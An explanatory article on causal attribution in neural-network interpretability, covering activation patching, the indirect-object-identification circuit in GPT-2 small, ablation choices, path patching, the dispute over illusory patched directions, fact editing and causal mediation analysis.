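# Causal attribution in neural networks: what it shows that a component carries part of a computation, and why the account may be neither complete nor unique

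## What it means to say that a component carries part of a computation

Causal attribution in neural networks is a method for finding out which parts of a trained network produce a given behaviour. A researcher changes the activity of one part while the network runs and, if the output changes, concludes that the part carries some of the computation. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks' internal mechanisms relate to what the networks do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this field is needed because people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Nobody wrote the algorithm that a finished language model runs, so researchers have to work it out by studying the model's internals.

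### The network as a causal model

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way that suits attribution. The input text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which becomes the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream is a running total that every later part of the network reads from and adds its output to.

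Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks both add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query at the current position and a key at each position up to that point, and the match between query and key determines how much weight, or attention, each position gets. The head then takes a weighted sum of another set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the stream at the current position. An MLP block transforms the stream's contents at one position at a time and adds the result. After the last layer, an unembedding turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the next one.

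If $x_i$ is the stream that enters layer $i$, $h_{i,j}$ the output of head $j$ in that layer and $m_i$ the output of its MLP block, then, leaving out a step that rescales the stream before each part reads it:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i' + m_i(x_i')$$

Because the stream is a sum, each head's output is a separate term that a researcher can replace. For the same reason, every part connects to every part in a later layer. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and 12 MLP blocks. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 connections among them, treating each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. A component is any part that a researcher chooses to treat as one unit: a head, an MLP block, a single neuron, a learned feature, or one of those connections.

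This graph can serve as an exact causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of the others. An intervention replaces some of those mechanisms with constants and leaves the rest unchanged. In a network, the variables are the activations, and the mechanisms are the formulas above with the trained weights filled in. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output. The components are then mediators, which are intermediate causes through which the input affects the output.

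An interpretability researcher already knows the network's causal graph, can set any activation to any value, and can rerun everything downstream exactly. An epidemiologist, by contrast, has to infer the graph from data and worry about unmeasured causes. Geiger and colleagues draw the same contrast between neural networks and systems such as weather, brains and economies.

In one obvious sense, as Geiger and colleagues admit, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but those facts don't help anyone understand it. Researchers want a short account that names a few components and describes the job of each. No single intervention supplies that account, and nobody can run every intervention. The heads of GPT-2 small alone form $2^{144}$ subsets, about $2 \times 10^{43}$. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of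 all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads. Beyond that scale, researchers have to choose which interventions to run and how to summarize the results, so even an exact method starts to depend on judgement.

### Fixing the behaviour

"Which components do factual recall?" has no answer as it stands. It gets one only when the researcher has turned the behaviour into a bounded computation, by setting four limits:

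- the inputs on which the claim should hold
- the output measure, a number that says how strongly the behaviour shows
- the contrast, usually between a clean input that produces the behaviour and a corrupted input that differs from it in some chosen respect
- the kind of component that the researcher will intervene on

The result of patching depends on the contrast between two prompts, and this is the limit people most easily overlook. Patching means running the network on a second prompt, saving a component's activation, and writing it into the run on the first prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If the second prompt is "The Louvre is in", the components whose replacement moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris" are the ones that process the landmark and look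 up its location. If the second prompt is "Il Colosseo è dentro", only the language changes, so patching locates where the model stores the language of the prompt. If the two prompts share the landmark and the language, but one is about the city and the other about the country, patching finds the part that determines which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves.

Patching between two prompts also misses any component that behaves the same way on both, however much the model's behaviour depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a pair of prompts about which country Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Patching between them will find components that distinguish the two politicians, but will miss whatever determines that the answer should be a country.

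The choice of output measure can also change the result, though less dramatically. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports patching experiments on the attention heads of GPT-2 small that used a single type of corrupted input. Two heads stood out as working against the right answer when the measure was the gap between the right and wrong answers' logits, but only one of them did when the measure was the right answer's probability.

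Patching results describe only the prompts tested, which people choose. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) objects that people currently decide which prompts count as the same task, and suggests instead defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit in the model. This definition requires circuits to be well defined, which is much disputed.

### Indirect object identification

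The best-known bounded computation in the field is indirect object identification (IOI), studied in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

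The main output measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It is positive when the model gives the right name the higher probability. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3% of the time. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

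A simple procedure is enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

The network need not do it that way, but Wang and colleagues argued that it roughly does. They proposed a circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections that produces the behaviour, made up of 26 attention heads in seven classes. In the table, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

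| Class | Heads | What it does in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use the record at "went" to produce the same kind of signal |
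| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up that signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Do the reverse of the name movers: lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

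The evidence for these descriptions is uneven. It is good for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues simulated each of the three attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They say they left out further checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They could only guess why the negative heads exist; perhaps these heads make the model less confident, which lowers its loss when it is wrong.

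The account did lead to one prediction. If the network finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the share of cases in which GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23%. Adding a mention of John instead of Mary caused no comparable rise. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

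All four limits apply to this result. The inputs are the 15 templates, and the measure is the logit difference. The contrast is with the same sentences containing three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and there is no single sensible answer. Changing this contrast changes the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that if the corrupted sentence only replaces one name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name.

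The circuit found also depends on which kinds of component the search covers. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads and left the MLP blocks running. The network still performed well when they removed any one MLP block after the first, but removing all of those together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model now favoured the wrong name. The 26-head circuit therefore accounts for what the heads contribute while the MLP blocks are running, and leaves the role of those blocks unexplained. In a narrower search, He and colleagues intervened on heads only at the last token of the sentence. That search can't find the duplicate token heads, which act earlier, at the second "John", so their absence from the second circuit doesn't contradict the first.

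The IOI circuit, published in 2022, is still the usual test case, although it describes GPT-2 small, a model of 117 million parameters that is tiny by present standards. Mahale ran experiments on the task in 2026, as did He and colleagues, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) both used the published groups of heads as a reference. Apart from habit, a decent reason to reuse the circuit is that other researchers fixed the roles of the heads years ago, so nobody can suspect a new study of picking them to suit its conclusion. IOI is useful for learning how attribution works and where it goes wrong, but it is a poor guide to what happens inside a large model. Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from those of larger models.

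### Four claims

The claim that head 9.9 carries part of the IOI computation means that, on sentences from the templates, replacing what the head sends to the logits with what it sends on the three-name version lowers the logit difference. Wang and colleagues showed this experimentally. Much more often, people want to make a broader claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual claim, that a circuit is a key mediator of a behaviour, with the usual evidence, that ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the prompts tested. (To ablate a component, or knock it out, is to overwrite its activation to remove its contribution.) The paper describes such evidence as "not yet a unique localisation".

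There are at least four different things one might be claiming, each stronger than the one before:

1. The component carries part of the effect: intervening on it changes the output measure.
2. The circuit is enough: it reproduces the behaviour with everything outside it ablated.
3. The circuit is complete: it contains everything the network uses for the behaviour.
4. The circuit is the only one: no other would pass the same tests.

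A component can carry part of the effect without being enough to produce it, alone or in a given group, because it may depend on other components. For example, the name movers copy whichever name they attend to, and they rely on the S-inhibition heads to shift their attention from "John" to "Mary".

A circuit can be sufficient to reproduce a behaviour without including every component the network uses to produce it. Wang and colleagues imagine a network that runs two identical sub-circuits side by side and gives the right answer if either one does. Each sub-circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself, but the network uses both, so an account that names only one omits half the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda note that in much of the literature, researchers test only whether a set of components is sufficient and do not claim that it is the smallest such set.

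A network can have more than one complete circuit. The whole network is trivially complete, and adding idle components to any complete circuit gives another. Showing that a circuit is complete therefore doesn't, by itself, rule out the others.

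## Choosing the contrast and the replacement value

Before intervening on head 9.9, a researcher must choose a replacement value (usually taken from a second input), the token position where it will be written, and the output metric to measure. Two teams that choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same component.

### The pair of inputs, the position and the measure

The tightest contrast is between two inputs that differ in one respect. Mueller and colleagues use subject-verb agreement as an example. To find what makes a model prefer "is" to "are" after "The key", a researcher patches in activations from "The keys". Only the grammatical number differs, so any component that changes the output is probably involved with number. As with the Merkel and Biden prompts, the comparison doesn't reveal whatever the two inputs share. Researchers also have to write the pairs carefully,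 and the method works best when there are only two values to compare.

Several contrasts together can separate signals that normally travel together. Wang and colleagues had found that the S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, but not what information the heads pass on. It could be the name itself (avoid "John") or its position (avoid the second name in the sentence). In an ordinary IOI sentence the two always agree, so the researchers built sentences in which they come apart. Swapping the names in the opening clause, to give "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", keeps the repeated name but reverses its position. Replacing the names with random ones keeps the position and scrambles the name. They then wrote the S-inhibition heads' outputs from the altered sentences into runs on the originals and measured the average logit difference:

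| Name signal | Position signal kept | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The logit difference is roughly $2.31 \times \text{position} + 0.99 \times \text{name}$, where a kept signal counts as +1, a reversed one as −1 and a random name as 0. The effects of the two signals add, and position has more than twice the effect of name, which no single pair of inputs would have shown.

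Every component produces a separate activation at each token, so Wang and colleagues count pairs of a head and a position. Their circuit makes up 1.1% of all such pairs. Patching between sentences requires their token positions to correspond, so they used only names, places and objects that are one token long.

The reported effect also depends on the choice of measure, which one of the disputes below is about. Suppose an intervention halves GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56. The right name is still about six times as probable as the wrong one, so the effect is large if measured by logit difference but zero if measured by counting changed answers.

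### What each replacement removes

It helps to split a component's activation on input $x$ into a typical level $\mu$ and a part that varies from input to input:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zeroing an activation removes both its mean and its deviation from the mean, $\delta(x)$. Replacing the activation with its mean removes only $\delta(x)$. Replacing it with the activation from another input $x'$ keeps the mean and swaps $\delta(x)$ for $\delta(x')$, and if $x'$ closely matches $x$, most of $\delta$ stays the same too.

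| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including the component's usual level | Nothing from the component |
| Mean over a reference set | Whatever varies within the set | Whatever is constant across the set |
| Value from another input (resampling) | Information specific to this input | The usual level, plus the other input's information |
| Value from a matched input | Only what differs between the two | Everything the pair has in common |

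Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary replacement value, and that later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. They found that zeroing gave noisy results, and used mean outputs instead.

Mean ablation requires choosing which inputs to average over. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so a duplicate token head's average output over IOI sentences would still signal the repetition, which the task depends on. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over the three-name sentences, which have the same grammar but no repetition. They averaged within each template separately because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. After this ablation, a head can still convey that a name belongs at some position, but not which name it is or whether it has occurred before.

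If a head's output takes one of two opposite values depending on which name comes first, the mean lies between them and doesn't match the output for any real sentence. Resampling avoids this problem by using the head's output from another sentence, but it also brings in information from that sentence.

Zeroing, averaging and resampling identify more components than substituting values from a matched input does, including some that are irrelevant to the behavior being studied. Mueller and colleagues imagine ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog". This might lower the probability the model assigns to "is" after "the dog", but it would reveal nothing general about how the model handles subject-verb agreement.

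### Neurons that matter without carrying the answer

The choice of replacement value can decide the whole result, as Yavuz (2026) found in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* with 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the wrong one. To choose the 12 neurons, Yavuz zeroed the neurons in two layers one at a time, kept the six with the largest effects, and added six more that a gradient-based estimate ranked highly.

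Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The effect of zeroing any subset of the group was almost exactly the sum of the effects of zeroing its neurons individually. On ten new questions, zeroing the same group cut the margin by 24%. Many researchers would have reported a set of capital-city neurons without testing further.

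Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with the values the same neurons had on other capital questions. This changed the margin by about 1% at most. Using each neuron's average over other capital questions had no larger effect.

This happens because these activations hardly change from one question to the next. Their typical size was 2.53, and their typical distance from the average over other questions was 0.12, so in the notation above, $\delta$ is about a twentieth of $\mu$. Zeroing removes $\mu$, on which the answer depends, while the other replacements change only $\delta$. The selection method probably contributed, since ranking neurons by the effect of zeroing them favours neurons with large activations, whether or not those activations vary between questions. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after the options changed places, which also hinted at the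 problem. A neuron that helped to pick out Paris would be unlikely to have the largest effect for every other country.

So the model needs these neurons, but nothing suggests they carry information about any particular capital. They could carry something that all the prompts share, such as the two-option format. Testing this would require a reference set without that format, just as Wang and colleagues needed sentences without a repeated name.

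Comparing the group with random neurons shows only that it matters more than an arbitrary group. To test whether it carries content, a researcher also has to replace its values with the same group's values from other inputs of the same kind. Yavuz calls this a content-matched control and recommends reporting both comparisons. The control doesn't always give a negative result. In a second study, on questions that take two steps of reasoning, values from other questions did disrupt the answer. The capital-city result comes from one small model and from interventions at the last token only, so the same neurons may have a more specific role earlier in the prompt.

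### Limiting a change to chosen routes

Replacing a head's output affects every later component that reads it. A fall in the logit difference might mean that the head writes the answer directly, or that it supplies something to another head that does. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell these apart. It changes what one head, the sender, passes to chosen receivers, and nothing else:

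1. Run the network on the original sentence and on the three-name version, and save the activations.
2. Run the original again with the sender's output taken from the three-name version. Hold every other head at its original output, but let the MLP blocks recompute.
3. Save the values that the receivers would take in this run.
4. Run the original one last time with the receivers set to those values, let everything after them recompute, and read off the logit difference.

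Step 2 keeps the other attention heads fixed, so any influence on the receivers travels either straight along the residual stream or through MLP blocks. A "direct" effect here means one that doesn't pass through another attention head.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first used the final residual stream as the receiver and found the three name movers, which sharply lowered the logit difference when patched, and the two negative name movers, which raised it. Using the name movers' queries as receivers then led them to the four S-inhibition heads, and using the S-inhibition heads' values led them to the duplicate token and induction heads. They averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

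Path patching measures a precisely defined effect, but under rather artificial conditions. It holds the other heads fixed, so they can't react to the change as they may well do in an ordinary ablation. It also puts the network into a state that mixes activations from two inputs and that perhaps no single input would produce.

### Can an intervention create the mechanism it finds?

How much such mixed states matter has been in dispute since 2023, mainly for interventions on something finer than a whole component. Many researchers think that networks represent features as directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. To patch along a direction $v$ of length one, they change an activation only as far as its projection on $v$ differs between two inputs, A and B:

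$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $v$ by training: it adjusts the direction until patching along it produces the wanted answer.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a direction can pass this test without playing any part in the network's normal computation. Their toy example has three hidden units and simply copies its input $x$ to its output:

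$$x \;\to\; (x,\, 0,\, x) \;\to\; 0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is zero for every input. Only the third carries information from the input to the output. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. This happens because the patch uses the variation in the first unit to give the second a nonzero value.

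They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to look for a direction encoding which name comes first, searching separately in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP block and in the residual stream after that layer. At least three quarters of the dimensions of an MLP block's hidden activations have no effect on its output, so DAS has plenty of disconnected variation to use. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means that the model on average favoured the wrong name, which was the aim of the patch.

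| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the rest of the network eliminates most of the effect in the MLP block, but leaves most of it intact in the residual stream.

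Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main argument was that good directions also fail the test. In the toy network, they took the direction of the third unit, which carries the computation, and removed its disconnected part, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder moved the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

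This counterexample is weaker than it looks because it leaves the remainder at its shortened length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a direction of length one, and stretching the remainder to that length makes the output 5 again. But the "illusory" direction, treated the same way, also gives 5. In a network with a single output, the test can't distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network are artificial, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the illusory direction take the role of the third unit. They say this doesn't apply to real models, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

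Wu and colleagues also objected to the output measure. They consider a search failed if the direction it finds changes only 4.2% of answers, whatever the effect on the logit difference. They note that if an intervention lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half but the model's behaviour stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one that reliably supplies half of the shift is important even if it can't change the answer alone. That seems right for attribution, because a measure that registers only changed answers would miss most of the components in any circuit where the computation is divided among them.

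The strangest number in the table is still the −8%. How can one direction of an activation have a large effect when the whole activation has none? Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that if you split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. Suppose the input changes an activation by $\Delta = (1, 0)$, while the output responds only to the second coordinate, $w = (0, 1)$. Patching the whole change does nothing. Patching along the diagonal $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ has the effect

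$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and patching along the other diagonal has the effect $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Neither half needs to be a mechanism in its own right.

Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to the objective used to train the direction. The usual DAS objective rewards raising the probability of the wanted answer without limit, so it favors directions that overshoot. When they changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of swapping the entire input, most of the excess at the network's last state disappeared. This held across fourteen models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They recommend patching the whole state at the same place and using that effect as the reference. By that standard, the residual-stream direction in the table overshoots a little (140.7% against 123.6%), and the MLP direction has an effect even though patching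 the whole activation does not shift the output the intended way.

Dormant pathways are one case of a wider problem in which interventions push activations outside the range that a network normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that this is common with several methods, including DAS and adding the average difference in activations between two classes of input. Much of this divergence is harmless because the unusual part of the activation does not affect later layers. But they also built a small network in which adding the average difference produced the expected change from class B to class A solely by activating a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input. They stress that whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim that the intervention is meant to support.

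To study how often this happens in real models, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", DAS readily found the planted pathways. When a pathway worked by driving individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on it. Measuring how unusual the patched activation was would not have revealed the problem, because on this task interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway lay closer to natural activations than genuine successes did.

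Liu and Chen then looked for the same thing in unmodified models. They held later neurons within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. Standard interventions almost never depended on out-of-range activity. The share was zero for patching a full activation and at most 0.8% for DAS. The one exception was a version of DAS that they barred from using the main directions of variation. About 30% of this version's successes on subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B appeared to depend on out-of-range activity.

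These low figures are only partly reassuring. When a planted pathway kept every neuron within its normal range, so that only the combination was unusual, the check caught at most 2.6% of cases. The interventions were also all in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the risk smaller, so the hidden activations of MLP blocks remain untested. The dispute raises few doubts about patching whole components. For a direction found by training, however, successful patching is not enough evidence, because training will use a dormant pathway if one is available.

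### Locating a fact and editing it

A related dispute began with attempts to find where a model stores facts. In 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a form of patching called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added random noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", so that the model lost the answer, and then restored clean activations one place at a time to see where "Paris" came back. This measures a denoising effect, which the next section defines. Restoring activations in the MLP blocks of the middle layers helped most. The researchers then changed facts by making a small edit to the weights of one of these blocks, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores them.

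Hase and colleagues (2023) showed that the same kind of edit also worked in layers where tracing had found little evidence of the fact, and that tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit. The edit's success therefore did not confirm the tracing result.

Makelov and colleagues proposed an explanation. They showed that patching an MLP block along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit like those Meng and colleagues used, which adds one simple pattern to a weight matrix. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, even if the fact is not stored in that layer. They also cite later findings that editing one fact often fails to change others that should follow from it, as one would expect if an edit forces an answer without changing what the model has stored.

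Wu and colleagues criticized the experiment behind this explanation. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only produce the other prompt's answer. This is a fair objection to treating such a direction as the model's representation of a fact, but it barely weakens the explanation of Hase's result. If many directions can force a given answer, as Wu and colleagues suspect, it isn't surprising that edits work in layers where the fact isn't stored.

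Tracing and editing thus support different claims. Tracing shows where restoring clean activity recovers an answer after one kind of corruption, while a successful edit shows that a change at some layer can produce a new answer. The edit is enough for someone who only wants to change the answer, even if it works through a pathway the model never normally uses.

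## Measuring how much of an effect passes through one component

Patching one component produces a number, such as a fall of 0.3 in the logit difference. To interpret that number as the component's contribution, a researcher needs a definition of how much of an input's effect passes through one part of a system. Interpretability researchers took their definition from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics.

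### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with a headache take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is called the mediator.

Let $a$ stand for taking the drug, $a'$ for not taking it, and $M$ for the amount of aspirin. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is then the outcome for a patient who takes the drug, but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. Pearl's three effects are:

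$$\text{total effect} = Y(a) - Y(a')$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

The total effect is the drug's effect when patients take whatever aspirin they like. The direct effect is the drug's effect when their aspirin intake doesn't change. The indirect effect was harder to define, because researchers can block the aspirin route by holding aspirin constant, but they can't block the direct route by holding anything constant. Pearl's solution was to withhold the drug and give patients the aspirin they would have taken with it. These direct and indirect effects are called "natural" because the patient's own habits set the aspirin level. If the researcher sets it instead, the result is a controlled direct effect, which can vary with the aspirin dose.

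The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, where each cause contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, but not in general. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug cures this patient, so the total effect is not zero. But the natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and the natural indirect effect is also zero if aspirin alone doesn't cure the disease.

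Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the indirect effect of starting the drug minus the direct effect of stopping it. If this patient stops the drug but keeps taking the aspirin, the cure is lost, so the direct effect of stopping is −1. The indirect effect of starting is 0, so the formula gives the correct total effect, 0 − (−1) = 1.

These quantities are hard to estimate in real patients because a researcher would have to know how much aspirin the same person takes both with and without the drug. This problem doesn't arise with a network, because the researcher can run it on both inputs.

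### The noising and denoising effects

In a network, the clean input takes the place of the drug, the corrupted input takes the place of no drug, and a component takes the place of the aspirin. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is now the output measure when the network runs on the clean input $a$ with component $M$ set to its value on the corrupted input $a'$. There are two ways to score the component:

$$\text{noising effect} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

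$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

The noising effect is how much of the behaviour the clean run loses when the component is given its value from the corrupted run. The denoising effect is how much the corrupted run regains when the component is given its value from the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda, who call the difference between the two underrated, write that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

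Researchers use "natural indirect effect" for both the denoising effect and the noising effect. Pearl's version keeps the treatment at its reference level, which makes it the denoising effect. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017) keep the treatment switched on, which makes it the noising effect. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, also use the term for the noising effect, and call the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect". *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes a "pure" from a "total" natural indirect effect. Comparing scores from two papers therefore requires checking which input the network was running on when the researchers patched it.

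Subtracting one score from the other gives the interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}$$

Both scores measure the effect of the same change in $M$, noising with the rest of the network in its clean state and denoising with the rest in its corrupted state. The interaction is the difference between these two effects. It is defined only when the replacement value comes from a second input. Zeroing a component or setting it to its mean has no denoising counterpart, because no input $a'$ produces that value.

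The denoising score is called the "pure indirect effect", but it has no better claim than the noising score to be the component's real contribution. Which input counts as clean is sometimes arbitrary, as with "The key" and "The keys". Swapping the labels turns each score into the other with its sign reversed and leaves the interaction unchanged.

### Two toy cases

Suppose $M$ has one alternative route, $B$, and both have the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The table gives the scores for three ways of combining them. The third row, included for comparison, averages $M$ and $B$.

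| Output | Clean run | Clean run, $M$ corrupted | Corrupted run, $M$ clean | Corrupted run | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ OR $B$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $M$ AND $B$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| $(M + B)/2$ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

A score of zero doesn't show that a component is irrelevant. In the OR case, where either $M$ or $B$ alone can produce the output, noising $M$ gives it a score of zero because $B$ still produces the output. In the AND case, where the output requires both, denoising $M$ gives it a score of zero because $B$ is still missing.

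A full score is just as easy to misread, because it doesn't show that a component is solely responsible for the effect. In the AND case, noising attributes the whole effect to $M$ and also to $B$, so their scores add up to 200%. Denoising does the same in the OR case. Dividing the credit between $M$ and $B$ requires a further rule.

Heimersheim and Nanda also use AND and OR gates, and they expect to find both in real transformers. Components that do the same job in parallel, such as a head and its backup, behave like an OR gate, while components that depend on one another in series behave like an AND gate.

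They also describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted input is a pair of random words. Noising picks out both words' embeddings, the head and the neuron. Of these, denoising picks out only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's clean value is enough to recover the answer, because that value already reflects what the embeddings and the head did in the clean run. So a late component can get a full denoising score for work that earlier components did.

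### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, were the first to make this kind of analysis popular for language models. They studied gender bias, mainly in GPT-2 models of several sizes. Given "The nurse said that", the model they use as an example gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. Their output measure is the ratio of the two, about 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rises to 13.1. They express effects as proportional changes:

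$$\text{total effect} = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

By Pearl's definition, the indirect effect through a neuron is the change in the model's output when the input remains the sentence about the nurse but the neuron is given the value it has in the sentence about the man. This intervention counts as denoising if the sentence about the man is the clean one.

To test attention heads, the researchers used a different set of sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the stereotype that the nurse is the woman, and "was screaming" goes against it. They changed "she" to "he" and patched each head's attention weights from that last word. A few heads in the middle layers had much larger effects than the rest. The researchers then built up a group of heads, adding the one that contributed most at each step, and found that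 ten were enough to match the effect of patching all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The other 134 may still have contributed, because many heads reduced the effect and could have cancelled out others that increased it.

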